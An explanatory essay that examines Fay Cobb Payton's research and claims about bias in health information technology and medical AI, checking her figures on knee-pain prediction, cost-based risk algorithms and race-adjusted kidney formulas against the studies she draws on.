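# Fay Cobb Payton on bias in health information technology and AI for health equity

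## Who Fay Cobb Payton is and who she says should design health technology

Fay Cobb Payton is an information systems scholar who studies how computer systems and artificial intelligence affect the health care that different groups receive. She argues that these systems can narrow or widen the gaps between groups, depending on whose data they use, who designs them and who checks their output. According to her official biography, *Fay Cobb Payton*, she directs the Institute for Data, Research and Innovation Science (IDRIS) at Rutgers University–Newark, where she is also a professor of mathematics and computer science. She is professor emerita at North Carolina State University (NC State). Before her doctorate, she worked in industry as an engineer, developer and consultant. She later served as a program director at the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds academic research,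 where she started a program to expand computing research at minority-serving institutions.

Health information technology (health IT) covers the systems that store, exchange and analyse health information, including electronic health records, websites for patients and tools that advise doctors on prescriptions. A health disparity is a difference in health or care between groups that is linked to social disadvantage. Health equity means that everyone has a fair chance to be healthy. Many obstacles to it lie outside the clinic, in living and working conditions such as income, transport, food and housing, which researchers call the social determinants of health.

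The remaining terms come from machine learning. A model learns from past cases, called its training data, to predict a quantity called its prediction target. Often nobody has recorded the quantity that matters, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the journalist Starre Vartan described designers who wanted to know how much care patients needed but used the patients' past health spending instead. A proxy misleads when its relation to the real quantity differs between groups, since two patients with the same bills may not be equally ill.

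### The 2011 editorial

Payton set out an early view of how people should design health IT in *Health Care IT* (2011), the introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems*. *Health Care IT* started from a 2010 report by the US president's council of science advisers. The council had found that almost 80 percent of physicians lacked even rudimentary digital records. It blamed, among other things, proprietary software that split up patients' data and a fee-for-service payment system that had steered health IT toward administration rather than care. Payton and her co-authors, Guy Paré, Cynthia LeRouge and Madhu Reddy, thought the council had missed an obstacle, the lack of work across disciplines. They approached the problem from the perspectives of process, people and patients.

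Their example of a process is a nurse giving a patient medication. The nurse follows both the organisation's protocol and an order in a computer system that sets the dose and time. Someone who studies only the software or only the protocol will miss how each affects the other, so Payton and colleagues recommend a "sociotechnical" view that treats the two as one system. In one study in the special issue, physicians at a large health maintenance organisation received computer notices proposing substitute drugs. They complied with some and not others, partly according to their workload and age, so the software could work as intended and still leave many prescriptions unchanged.

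In discussing people, the editorial claims that many of the main barriers to electronic records are not technical. For instance, physicians worry about time and privacy, and buyers face many vendors that may not stay in business. The editorial therefore maps the stakeholders: government and non-profit agencies, health care providers, professional associations, regulators and standards bodies, private vendors, the administrators of health organisations, health care consumers, and academic researchers. The map is useful mainly for making sure no one is forgotten. Designers often misidentify the user of a system, who may be a pharmacist or a relative caring for the patient at home. Insurers may never use a telemedicine device, but they can keep it out of general use by declining to pay for it.

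People with a stake in health technology also want different things from it. In one hospital study that Payton and colleagues discuss, physicians and nurses each tended to reach agreement on a new clinical system within their own profession, but conflict between the professions often followed. Including everyone in design discussions therefore doesn't settle the design, but it reveals disagreements before the hospital has paid for the software.

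The patient perspective rests on patient-centred care, the idea that medical decisions should take account of the patient's views and circumstances. Payton and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "empowering" patients: teaching them enough medicine to look after themselves, letting them choose as consumers, or helping them act with others in a support group or community. They also report a study of a web portal for British patients with type 2 diabetes. Patients who knew little about computers could still use it. Low confidence in their ability to use a computer was a more serious barrier, which a designer who tested only for technical skill would have missed.

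The editorial recommends interdisciplinary rather than multidisciplinary work. In a multidisciplinary project, each field contributes but keeps its own methods; a programmer might write the software and a nurse comment on it. In an interdisciplinary project, the members integrate their methods and theories, so each must learn something of the others' fields. The collaboration may outlast the project or grow into a new field.

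Payton drew the practical conclusion in a university press release, which Medical Xpress carried as *Health care IT providers need to do more to solicit user feedback* (2011). She suggested that development teams may want to include doctors, nurses, social workers and other end users, because "IT expertise alone does not ensure the best possible product." The editorial can support that suggestion, but not the stronger claim that systems fail when IT specialists build them alone, because Payton and her co-authors did not compare systems built with clinicians against systems built without them. In the studies they had, organisational and human factors affected how a technology worked, which is a good reason to consult users but doesn't show how much a hospital would gain by doing so.

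The editorial hardly discusses race. The phrase "health disparities" appears once in its body, in a list of problems that call for several disciplines, and "ethnic and socioeconomic disparities" appears once, in a list of things that patient-centred care may help with. The map groups people by their role in the health system and puts all patients under one heading, without distinguishing them by race or wealth.

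### HIV information for Black women at college

In another line of research, however, Payton was already asking what happens when designers have the wrong patient in mind. For *Contemplating public policy in AIDS/HIV online content*, Payton and Kiwanuka-Tondo (2009) spent 14 months working with health care experts and practitioners to interpret what a leading government health website conveyed to Black women about HIV. They used the term "spirit" for the meaning a technology communicates to its users, beyond its functions, and concluded that a site's spirit may exclude some of the people it is supposed to serve, intentionally or not. Because their informants were professionals, the study did not establish whether Black women themselves felt excluded.

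In *Online HIV prevention information*, Payton, Kvasny and Kiwanuka-Tondo (2014) sought the views of Black women at college. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated at the time that Black women contracted HIV at more than 15 times the rate of white women. The researchers held three focus groups with women aged 18 to 24, showed them the National Institutes of Health website, and had two teams of coders sort the transcripts into themes. The sample was small, and its exact size is unclear because the paper gives 45 in its introduction and 40 in its methods, while the three groups add up to 41. The women came from one region of the country, and about 63 percent were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), so they were probably more at ease with technical material than most students.

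Even so, many of them found the government sites hard to read. They trusted the information but thought the pages had been written for researchers. Pictures also put them off. One woman explained that if a site showed prostitutes or drug users, she would conclude that she was not at risk. The women asked for plain language, personal stories and images of ordinary college students like themselves. They also wanted statistics on Black women, and they wanted sites to link risk to what a person does rather than to the group she belongs to, which would be somewhat hard to do on the same page.

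The team then built a site called myHealthImpactNetwork to meet these wishes. Payton and Kvasny (2016) describe it in *Online HIV Awareness and Technology Affordance Benefits for Black Female Collegians*. Three students worked on the design team under Payton's supervision. The site had infographics, a map of HIV prevalence and affirming images of Black people. It also had accounts on Twitter, Tumblr and YouTube, because women in the earlier research had asked for a social media presence.

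Many of the intended users avoided the project. At the more northern of the study's two universities, none of the participants followed it on Twitter, although most had an active account. One said that people would automatically assume she was HIV-positive. Payton and Kvasny call this stigma by association, meaning that a woman can be stigmatized just for being seen reading about HIV, even if she doesn't have it. In NC State's *Study Finds Online HIV Prevention Resources Face Resistance From Black Female College Students*, Payton reported that participants thought well of the material but would have preferred it on paper, which leaves no electronic trace for friends or family to find. "We thought it would resonate and be accepted," she said, "and we were wrong." The team later expanded the site to cover mental health, fitness and health insurance, and to address Black men as well.

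This evidence has limits. The abstract reports 11 focus groups with 60 women, but the methods section reports six groups with 40 women. The study had no comparison site and did not measure whether anyone learned more about HIV or avoided infection. Payton and Kvasny also note that earlier research had found the opposite pattern, with people more inclined to turn to the web when a condition carried a stigma. They attribute the difference to the kind of use, since people can search privately but reveal their interest when they follow an account.

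The designers had done much of what the 2011 editorial recommends. They asked the intended users what they wanted, gave it to them, and had students on the team, but they still misjudged how the women would behave. They corrected this by going back to the users once there was something to use. People can say in a focus group that they want social media and then find, once the account exists, that they would rather not be seen with it.

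### From consulting users to hiring them

Payton's book *Leveraging Intersectionality: Seeing and Not Seeing* (2014) is about employment. She took the term intersectionality from the law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw. It means that a person's experience depends on how race, gender, age, religion and other markers combine, and on how other people see that combination. A Black woman in engineering may meet obstacles that separate studies of women and of Black engineers would miss. In NC State's *Intersectionality* (2014), an interview about the book, Payton said that STEM fields have trouble retaining women and Black, Hispanic and Native American workers and bringing them into leadership. She called this a loss to the workforce as well as to the people shut out. She also connected it with design, saying she had read of inventions that people did not use as intended because the inventors had not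 understood the neighbourhood or culture they were meant for.

Nine years later she applied this to medical AI. In *Without Small Data, AI in Health Care Contributes to Disparities* (2023), an opinion essay for Scientific American, Payton criticized developers for neglecting "small data", her term for information about patients' experience and circumstances, and then asked who gathers the data and builds the algorithms. The 2011 stakeholder map had sorted people by job, whereas here she was concerned with who gets those jobs. "The data problem points to a talent problem," she wrote. She reasons that doctors who look like their patients, and know something of the places where they live, are more likely to ask the questions that produce small data, and she holds that the same is true of developers.

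For the shortage of Black and Hispanic doctors, Payton cites figures from 2018, when 5 percent of active US physicians identified as Black and about 6 percent as Hispanic. The shares have changed little since. *Physician Workforce Diversity by Race and Ethnicity*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, puts them at 6 percent Black and 7 percent Hispanic, compared with 12 percent and about 20 percent of the population. *Hispanic and Black people are underrepresented as doctors*, from the market research firm EMARKETER, dates the KFF data to 2023. The one-point increases may not mean much, since counts differ. Axios' *California sees small drop in Black med school students* (2025) still gave the Black share of doctors as 5 percent, compared with 14 percent of the population. Payton is less exact about developers. A Rutgers-Newark article on her later research reports that the share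 from underrepresented groups is even lower, but gives no figure.

So the shortage is real, at least among doctors, but it is harder to establish that it does the harm Payton attributes to it. There is some support for her view in the case of doctors. In the Scientific American article on the spending algorithm, Vartan mentions a 2018 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US economics institute. She describes it as showing that Black patients have better health outcomes with Black doctors because they trust them more. She gives no effect size, and "outcomes" could mean longer survival or only that a patient agreed to a test. Longer survival would be much stronger evidence for Payton's view. And if the benefit comes from trust between patient and doctor, that is no reason to expect the same benefit from a programmer the patient never meets.

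The evidence that diverse development teams reduce bias is mostly opinion. *The Perspective of Software Professionals on Algorithmic Racism* (2023) asked people in the industry how to deal with algorithmic racism. Of those asked, 44 percent put more diverse datasets first, and just over 20 percent said that teams needed to become more diverse. Practitioners in the case study *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) treated limited diversity among developers as a warning sign of bias. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) concludes that diverse teams are better placed to consider the wider social effects of what they build. That is plausible and agrees with Payton, but none of these works shows that a diverse team's model made less biased predictions than another team's.

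An experiment by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, comes closer to a test. They had about 400 AI engineers each build an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics, and randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, and awareness and technical knowledge of AI ethics. They checked 8.2 million predictions against the true scores of 20,000 people. Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. About a third of the benefit of better data was indirect, because engineers who received it worked harder and responded more to incentives.

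This suggests that an organisation worried about bias should spend its money on data before it worries about who writes the code, but it is limited evidence against Payton. The engineers in the experiment worked with data that the researchers had assigned to them, while her argument is largely about the earlier stage, when somebody decides what to ask patients and what to record. A more diverse staff, if it helps at all, may well help there by noticing that nobody has written down how a patient gets to the clinic. The experiment could not detect such an effect. It also tested engineers one at a time, so it doesn't show what a mixed team would do, and its task, predicting mathematics scores, is very different from medicine.

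Payton tends to treat consulting users and changing who is employed as one proposal, but they need separate defences. The evidence for consulting users is better. Her studies are small, but they show designers learning things from users that they had failed to guess. A team of any composition can consult users, provided that it goes back to them after the launch. Changing who is employed is justified whatever its effect on software, because unfair exclusion from good jobs is wrong, and changing who becomes a doctor may also improve care. The idea that it would make models less biased is reasonable but unproven.

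It would also be a slow remedy. In California, Axios reports, 6.7 percent of new medical students identified as Black in 1978 and 6 percent in 2025, though the comparison is rough because the way the forms record race has changed. A hospital choosing an AI system this year will have to learn about its Black patients' lives mainly by asking them.

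## The diabetes study and the case for "small data"

Payton's main example of what goes wrong when nobody asks comes from a talk about diabetes, which she describes in her September 2023 essay in Scientific American. Several years earlier, she heard a keynote speaker at an international health care conference present an AI tool that looked for patterns in patients' data to help doctors plan diabetes treatment. The project was aimed at poorer Americans. The speaker described its typical participant as a 55-year-old Black woman who read at a seventh- or eighth-grade level, had a body mass index suggesting obesity, and rarely adhered to her treatment plan.

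According to Payton, the algorithm relied on medications, laboratory tests and diagnosis codes, among other things, and the study reduced adherence to a yes or a no. She thinks it left out that some participants had to travel for more than an hour by bus or train to reach a medical center, and that others had jobs that made it hard to see a doctor during business hours. The model also did not account for food deserts, places where nutritious food is hard to get, although food insecurity affects 16 percent of people with diabetes and 9 percent of people without it. With this information, she argues, doctors could have seen why a woman might not keep up with frequent office visits, several medications a day, exercise and support groups. They could then have offered her longer-acting drugs, or care that did not require travel. Instead, Payton took the study's message to be that the typical Black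 woman in it did not care about her condition.

Payton calls this missing information small data. It includes patients' choices, knowledge and circumstances, and "small" does not refer to the number of patients. She contrasts it with big data, by which she means medical records, images and biomarker values (measurements such as blood sugar). A hospital can look up some small data, such as a travel time or a neighbourhood's poverty rate, without meeting the patient, but only the patient can explain why she skipped a visit. Payton stresses such explanations in the Rutgers-Newark article on her research. People assume that patients are not adhering, she says, "because no one talked to them about the why".

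Payton does not name the study, the speaker or the conference, so nobody can check her account. Her one technical detail, that the model was "based on a platform called R", does not help identify it, because R is a general programming language for statistics. Her phrase "among other things" means the tool may have used some social data. She doesn't explain how she knows about the participants' bus journeys. It is also unclear whether adherence was the model's prediction target, one of its inputs, or only something the speaker mentioned about the patients. The story illustrates a mistake developers could easily make, but it is not evidence of how often they make it.

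### What would help a patient who misses visits

Payton presents training AI on small data as a single remedy, but her essay contains three proposals: giving the model more inputs, no longer treating adherence as a yes-or-no matter, and offering patients different treatments. Each can be carried out without the others, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a woman named Denise has type 2 diabetes and lives 80 minutes by bus from her clinic. She takes her pills almost every day but gets to only five of her 12 planned visits a year, because each one costs her half a day's pay. The clinic records her as non-adherent because she attends fewer than nine visits. A model trained on such records uses her medications, laboratory tests and diagnosis codes to estimate a 60 percent chance that she will be non-adherent next year.

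The developers now add travel time as an input. Patients with long journeys miss more visits, so the model's estimate for Denise rises to 85 percent. The prediction is better, but it doesn't help her by itself. Her plan still has 12 visits, and a doctor who sees only the score may conclude, with more confidence than before, that she is unreliable.

Suppose the developers change the prediction target instead. The clinic records pill-taking and attendance separately and notes why each patient missed a visit, and the model predicts which obstacle a patient is likely to face. For Denise, it would predict transport, which a clinic can help with. Tal (2023), a philosopher at McGill University, calls the general problem "target specification bias": designers build a tool to predict something slightly different from what a doctor wants to know. Tal argues that improving the data or the model alone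 cannot remove this bias, since a model can predict the wrong quantity very accurately.

Iacobelli, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried something close to this in *Predicting Social Determinants of Health in Patient Navigation*, using records from two Chicago programs in which staff called navigators help patients reach care. In one program, which covered 330 patients, the navigators had sorted patients' obstacles into 22 categories, including transportation, distance and work schedules. The best model predicted the right obstacle about 71 percent of the time. A second experiment added information such as each patient's travel time to a hospital, and its best result was 73 percent. But accuracy varied greatly between obstacles, and most of the records in the first program were about language difficulties, so the overall figure may be a poor guide to how well such a model would find someone like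 Denise.

The remaining proposal is to offer a wider range of treatments. If the clinic replaced eight of the visits with phone calls, Denise would benefit at once, and the clinic could offer calls to everyone without using AI. A model cannot usefully recommend phone calls to a clinic that doesn't provide them. It also cannot learn from past cases how patients like Denise fare with calls if every past patient had the 12-visit plan, so somebody has to try calls first.

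A related problem can arise when judging which treatment is best. *Big Data Analytics and the Struggle for Equity in Health Care* warns of bias when researchers measure a treatment's benefits only among the patients who adhere to it. The 12-visit plan may look excellent in such data because the people who managed all 12 visits did well, but a less demanding plan could still be better for Denise.

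Adding data, the proposal in the essay's title, therefore helps least on its own. It helps when a clinic uses the data to ask a better question or offer a different treatment.

### The figure of "4.7 times"

Payton also supports her case with statistics, but she misstates one of them. She writes that, "relative to the standard deviation", algorithmic predictions "account for 4.7 times more health disparities in pain". In the same sentence she goes on to racial biases in cardiology, radiology and nephrology, so a reader would naturally think that algorithms make disparities in pain nearly five times worse. She gives no source, but the number matches a 2021 study of knee pain by a team that included the Stanford computer scientist Jure Leskovec, and that study found something close to the opposite.

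The team wanted to explain why Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. As Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) explains, some people had suspected causes outside the knee, such as stress. But the scale radiologists use to grade these X-rays dates from the 1950s and was based on a population that was not very diverse, so it might be missing something inside the knee.

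The researchers used data on 4,172 US patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The patients had rated their own pain, and the researchers converted the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. They trained a neural network on data from 2,877 of the patients to predict pain scores from X-rays alone, and tested it on the other 1,295.

Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. When the researchers compared patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades explained only 9 percent of it. When they compared patients with the same predicted score from the network, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the network explained 43 percent, or 4.7 times as much as the grades. The ratio is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.2 to 11.8, largely because its denominator,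 the 9 percent, is so small.

The essay misstates the result. "Account for" is a statistical term here, meaning that the algorithm explained more of an existing gap. "Standard deviation" seems to be a slip for the "standard measures" that radiologists use. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the same study as its example of an algorithm that researchers built to remedy health disparities.

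The correct result would have supported Payton's argument better. When the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, it explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients averaged 4.9 times. This is experimental evidence for diverse training data, and it is stronger than any evidence Payton has for diverse development teams. The study also supports her belief in listening to patients, since the network learned from their own reports of pain. The network's scores could also affect treatment. Under a simulated rule for who might be considered for knee surgery, replacing the radiologist's grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that were eligible from 11 to 22 percent.

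The knee study is much weaker support for adding social data. Patients' experience of pain was what the network learned to predict, and its input was an X-ray, which is big data in Payton's sense. If the researchers had tried to explain the racial gap in pain with data on income or stress, they might have blamed the patients' lives and missed a treatable problem in the joint. "The pain is in the knee," Leskovec told Stanford HAI. That goes a little far, given that 57 percent of the gap remained unexplained. The network also explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain among patients, compared with 10 percent for the radiologists' grades. The team could not say which features of the knee the network was using, and did not test whether it improved care.

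### Where the training data come from

In the Rutgers-Newark article, Payton says that "most U.S. patient data comes from three states: California, Massachusetts and New York." Again she gives no source. The claim probably began with a survey that Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and summarize in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020). They looked for studies from 2015 to 2019 that had used US patients to train deep-learning algorithms to make diagnoses from medical images. They found 74, and in 56 of these they could identify the location of at least one group of patients. Of the 56, 22 used patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts and 14 from New York. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) adds that 71 percent of the studies with a known location used patients from at least one of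 these states, and about 60 percent used patients from no other state. Thirty-four states, including Mississippi, did not appear in any of them.

This concentration is striking, since only about a fifth of Americans live in the three states, but the finding is narrower than Payton's claim. Hospitals in every state hold patient data. The survey counted studies rather than patients, stopped in 2019, and covered only published algorithms that read images, so it would have excluded a diabetes tool built on prescriptions and laboratory tests. Kaushal and colleagues also overstate the finding in their list of takeaways, where they write that the three states supplied the vast majority of "the health data used to build AI algorithms".

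The survey did not show that the algorithms perform worse elsewhere, either. Altman is concerned because geography correlates with diet, weather and exposure to pollution, any of which might make patients in one state a poor guide to patients in another. The knee study makes this worry more credible, though it varied patients' race, income and education rather than their location. Health Imaging's *Lack of diverse datasets in AI research puts patients at risk* describes an imbalance between countries as well. In a review of 7,314 AI studies, 40.8 percent of the datasets came from the United States and 13.7 percent from China.

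Payton illustrates her remark with patients in rural Mississippi who may not be able to catch a reliable train or bus. This obstacle is serious, but it is a different problem. More X-rays from Mississippi might help an algorithm read X-rays from Mississippi, but somebody would still have to record how the patients travel, because X-rays don't contain that information.

### Whether social data improve predictions

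Several research groups have tested part of Payton's proposal by adding social data to predictive models, with conflicting results. *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk* found that social data substantially improved predictions of which patients would return to hospital, and that the model with social data was particularly good at identifying high-risk patients from disadvantaged backgrounds. *Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery* also predicted readmission, but found that adding a measure of neighbourhood social vulnerability to the clinical data did not improve accuracy.

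Research on heart disease has produced similarly mixed results. In *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, unemployment was strongly associated with death from cardiovascular disease, but adding it to PREVENT, a formula for estimating cardiovascular risk, improved the predictions only modestly. Some earlier studies discussed in the paper found no improvement, while one found a modest improvement among Black participants.

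Social factors can matter a great deal to health but add little to a prediction, probably because poverty affects blood pressure, blood sugar and other things that doctors already measure, so the model already has much of the information. If so, these studies are not a very good test of Payton's example. A blood test may reflect years of poor food, but it won't show that the clinic is 80 minutes away. Social data ought to be more useful for predicting missed visits than for predicting heart attacks.

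The test closest to her example comes from Gou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction*. They adapted a social-risk score, which their team had developed for people with type 2 diabetes, to 17,857 adults at primary care clinics in Florida. The model predicted who would be admitted to hospital within a year from age, sex, race and ten social and behavioural facts, such as education, housing and food insecurity. Given one patient who was admitted and one who was not, the best version rated the admitted patient as higher risk about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So social facts have some predictive value, but because the model used no laboratory results or diagnoses, the test doesn't show how much they would add to a medical record.

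A model can become more accurate without becoming fairer. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) distinguishes using social circumstances as inputs from using them to judge a model. In its test, which predicted people's incomes rather than their health, adding a measure of neighbourhood deprivation changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Denise's clinic could use social circumstances to judge its model by comparing the model's errors for patients with long journeys and patients with short ones, even if travel time was not an input. Kumar, Malin and colleagues (2024), in *AI in Biomedicine*, suggest testing algorithms both with and without social data, which would at least show a hospital whether the extra inputs made a difference.

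All this research concerns prediction, but Payton mainly wants doctors to offer treatments that patients can follow, and predictive accuracy is a poor measure of that. If Denise's clinic responded to her 85 percent score by switching her to phone calls, and she then kept every appointment, the prediction would be wrong even though the clinic had done its job.

### Missing records, privacy and denial of care

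Social data are often missing from patients' records, so models can't use them. Medical billing systems have codes for circumstances such as homelessness and unemployment, but *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that doctors use them as little as 2 percent of the time, even in populations with documented social needs. The Florida data had a similar weakness. More than 99 percent of the entries for smoking, alcohol and drug use were "unknown", while 93 percent of patients had a flag for financial constraints. Fields that are the same for nearly every patient do little to help a model tell patients apart.

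The gaps are also uneven. In *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 108 studies, mainly on wearable devices, health apps and the AI systems that use their data. They concluded that the patients who most need help are often the most likely to be missing from the training data. The same may happen in a clinic, where staff have seven fewer chances a year to ask Denise about the bus because she misses seven visits.

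Language models can recover some of what the codes omit, because doctors often mention a patient's circumstances in their written notes. *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs* (2025) describes a model that extracts 13 kinds of social information from French clinical notes and finds more of this information than the structured part of the record contains. The model cannot recover information that the doctor didn't ask about or the patient didn't share. Iacobelli and colleagues note that patients are often reluctant to disclose their difficulties and that navigators may need several conversations to learn about them.

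That reluctance can be reasonable. A patient may not want a record of her debts or her eviction passed from one institution to another, and Kumar and colleagues note that using sensitive data raises particular privacy concerns for vulnerable groups. The students in Payton's own HIV research stayed away from a project they thought well of because other people might see them following it. Her 2023 essay does not discuss this problem.

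The most serious objection to small data is that an institution could use it against the patients it describes. *Exploring the Association Between Social Determinants of Health and Telehealth Utilization*, a study of 294 adults with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, found that insurance and homeownership were among the strongest predictors of who used remote care. It warns that a clinic using such a model to decide whom to contact could systematically put disadvantaged patients lower on the list. *Big Data Analytics and the Struggle for Equity in Health Care* raises the similar concern that better predictions will lead health systems to direct scarce resources to the groups with the best ratio of benefit to cost.

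Suppose Denise's clinic has 50 places in a diabetes coaching program. If it gives them to the patients most likely to attend, she will miss out because it knows about her bus journey. If it uses the same information to decide whom to phone, she will be among the first to get a call. Payton clearly intends the second use, but a hospital that collects the data can do either, so a patient has good reason to ask which it will be before she answers questions about how she gets to appointments.

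## A cost-based algorithm, race-adjusted formulas and pulse oximeters

Payton gave a keynote in 2025 at the student-run Minority Health Conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Rose Hoban reports in NC Health News that Payton described an algorithm that chose patients for extra care, and others that lowered Black patients' priority for kidney transplants and led to more caesareans among Black mothers. Payton's 2023 essay in Scientific American gives another example, the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen. The errors arise in different ways, so a remedy for one may not help with another, or may make it worse.

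### An algorithm that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial tool that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a care management program, which gave people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. The sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of insured patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

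The tool calculated each score from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, but did not use race. It was designed to predict each patient's cost in the following year, the proxy for need that Vartan described, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

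Cost was a misleading measure of need because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and child care are among the reasons, and these are the kind of small data that Payton wants clinics to record. They also mention discrimination and distrust, and cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. This appears to be the 2018 working paper that Vartan described as showing better "outcomes". If so, the outcome was preventive care, not longer survival.

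Denise, the invented patient with the 80-minute bus journey, shows how two patients can have the same costs even when one is sicker. Suppose she is Black and has five chronic conditions. She misses most of her appointments, so her bills come to only $9,000 a year. Karen, who is white and lives near the clinic, has three conditions and keeps every appointment, and her bills also come to $9,000. If their costs are the same next year, a model that predicts $9,000 for each woman is correct, but it gives them equal priority for the program although Denise is sicker. A model that correctly predicted the number of active conditions would put Denise first.

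The researchers tested this kind of change by training three new models in the same way, without race, and varying only the prediction target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Prediction target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
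| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group but missed some expensive patients. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health and cost. With the original target, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

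Doctors had corrected little of this bias themselves. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2 percent were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 percent.

### The figure of 47 percent

Hoban reports that removing cost from the algorithm or adding race to it would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 47 percent, but this misdescribes the study. She does not put the claim in quotation marks, so the wording may be hers or Payton's.

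Obermeyer and colleagues got the figure, 46.5 percent before rounding, by simulating swaps between patients near the cutoff. They compared the white patient just above it with the Black patient just below it, swapped the two if the white patient had fewer chronic conditions, and continued until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation didn't remove cost or add race as an input. It measures the bias but is a poor forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve, because it used patients' actual health, which a real model has to predict. The swaps also went in only one direction, so a sick white patient below the cutoff never displaced anyone. The 26.7 percent in the table is a better guide to what changing the target would do. The misreading is understandable, since the study's abstract presents 46.5 percent as the result of "remedying this disparity" and doesn't mention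 the swaps.

Adding race to a model that still predicts cost could do harm. Suppose Linda, who is white, has the same five conditions as Denise. A model that uses only diagnoses predicts the same cost for both women. If the developers add race, the model can learn from past cases that Black patients with that many conditions cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients. Its estimate for Denise falls, its estimate for Linda rises, and Denise moves down the list. The model now predicts cost more accurately but is worse at finding the patient who needs help. Adding race to the hospital's own tool would probably have had little effect, and so would not have fixed it, because the tool already used past costs and its predictions were about right for both groups.

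Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give a general condition for leaving an input out. Let Y be need, Y′ the proxy (here, cost), Z the input in question and X all the other inputs. Suppose that among patients with the same X, Z is associated with lower cost but greater need, so that Cov(Y′, Z | X) is negative and Cov(Y, Z | X) is positive. Then a cost model without Z will predict need at least as well, by mean squared error, as a cost model with it, provided the model's prediction is linear in Z. The same holds if both signs are reversed. Race would meet the condition if Black patients cost less than white patients with the same recorded diagnoses but were in fact sicker. A developer can calculate the first covariance from ordinary records, but the second requires a measure of need, which the developer lacks.

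Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data. Both of their models predicted cost. One used 150 inputs, including race, age, sex and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. This gives some support to removing cost, even if only past costs are removed from the inputs. Because the smaller model left out race along with the other inputs, the test can't show how much race mattered, but it doesn't support adding race.

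### Race in kidney and childbirth formulas

Unlike the cost algorithm, which produced a racial bias without using race, the kidney formula included race as an explicit term. Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by their filtration rate, which is hard to measure directly. Laboratories therefore estimate it, mainly from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026), the developers of an equation published in 1999 included race on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average, and so would have more creatinine at the same level of kidney function. The equation raised every Black patient's result by 21 percent. Its 2009 successor raised it by 15.9 percent, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular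 Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*.

The multiplier mattered most for patients near a threshold. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start accumulating transplant waiting time when their estimated rate falls to 20. Under the 2009 equation, a white patient with a result of 18 qualified, but a Black patient of the same age and sex, with the same creatinine, had a result of 18 × 1.159, or 20.9, and did not qualify until her kidneys got worse. Payton accurately describes this as lower priority.

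In 2021 a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended removing race from the formula. For the replacement, developers refitted the whole formula without race instead of only dropping the multiplier. The national transplant network required hospitals to use the new equation from July 2022. From January 2023, hospitals also had to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed, according to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

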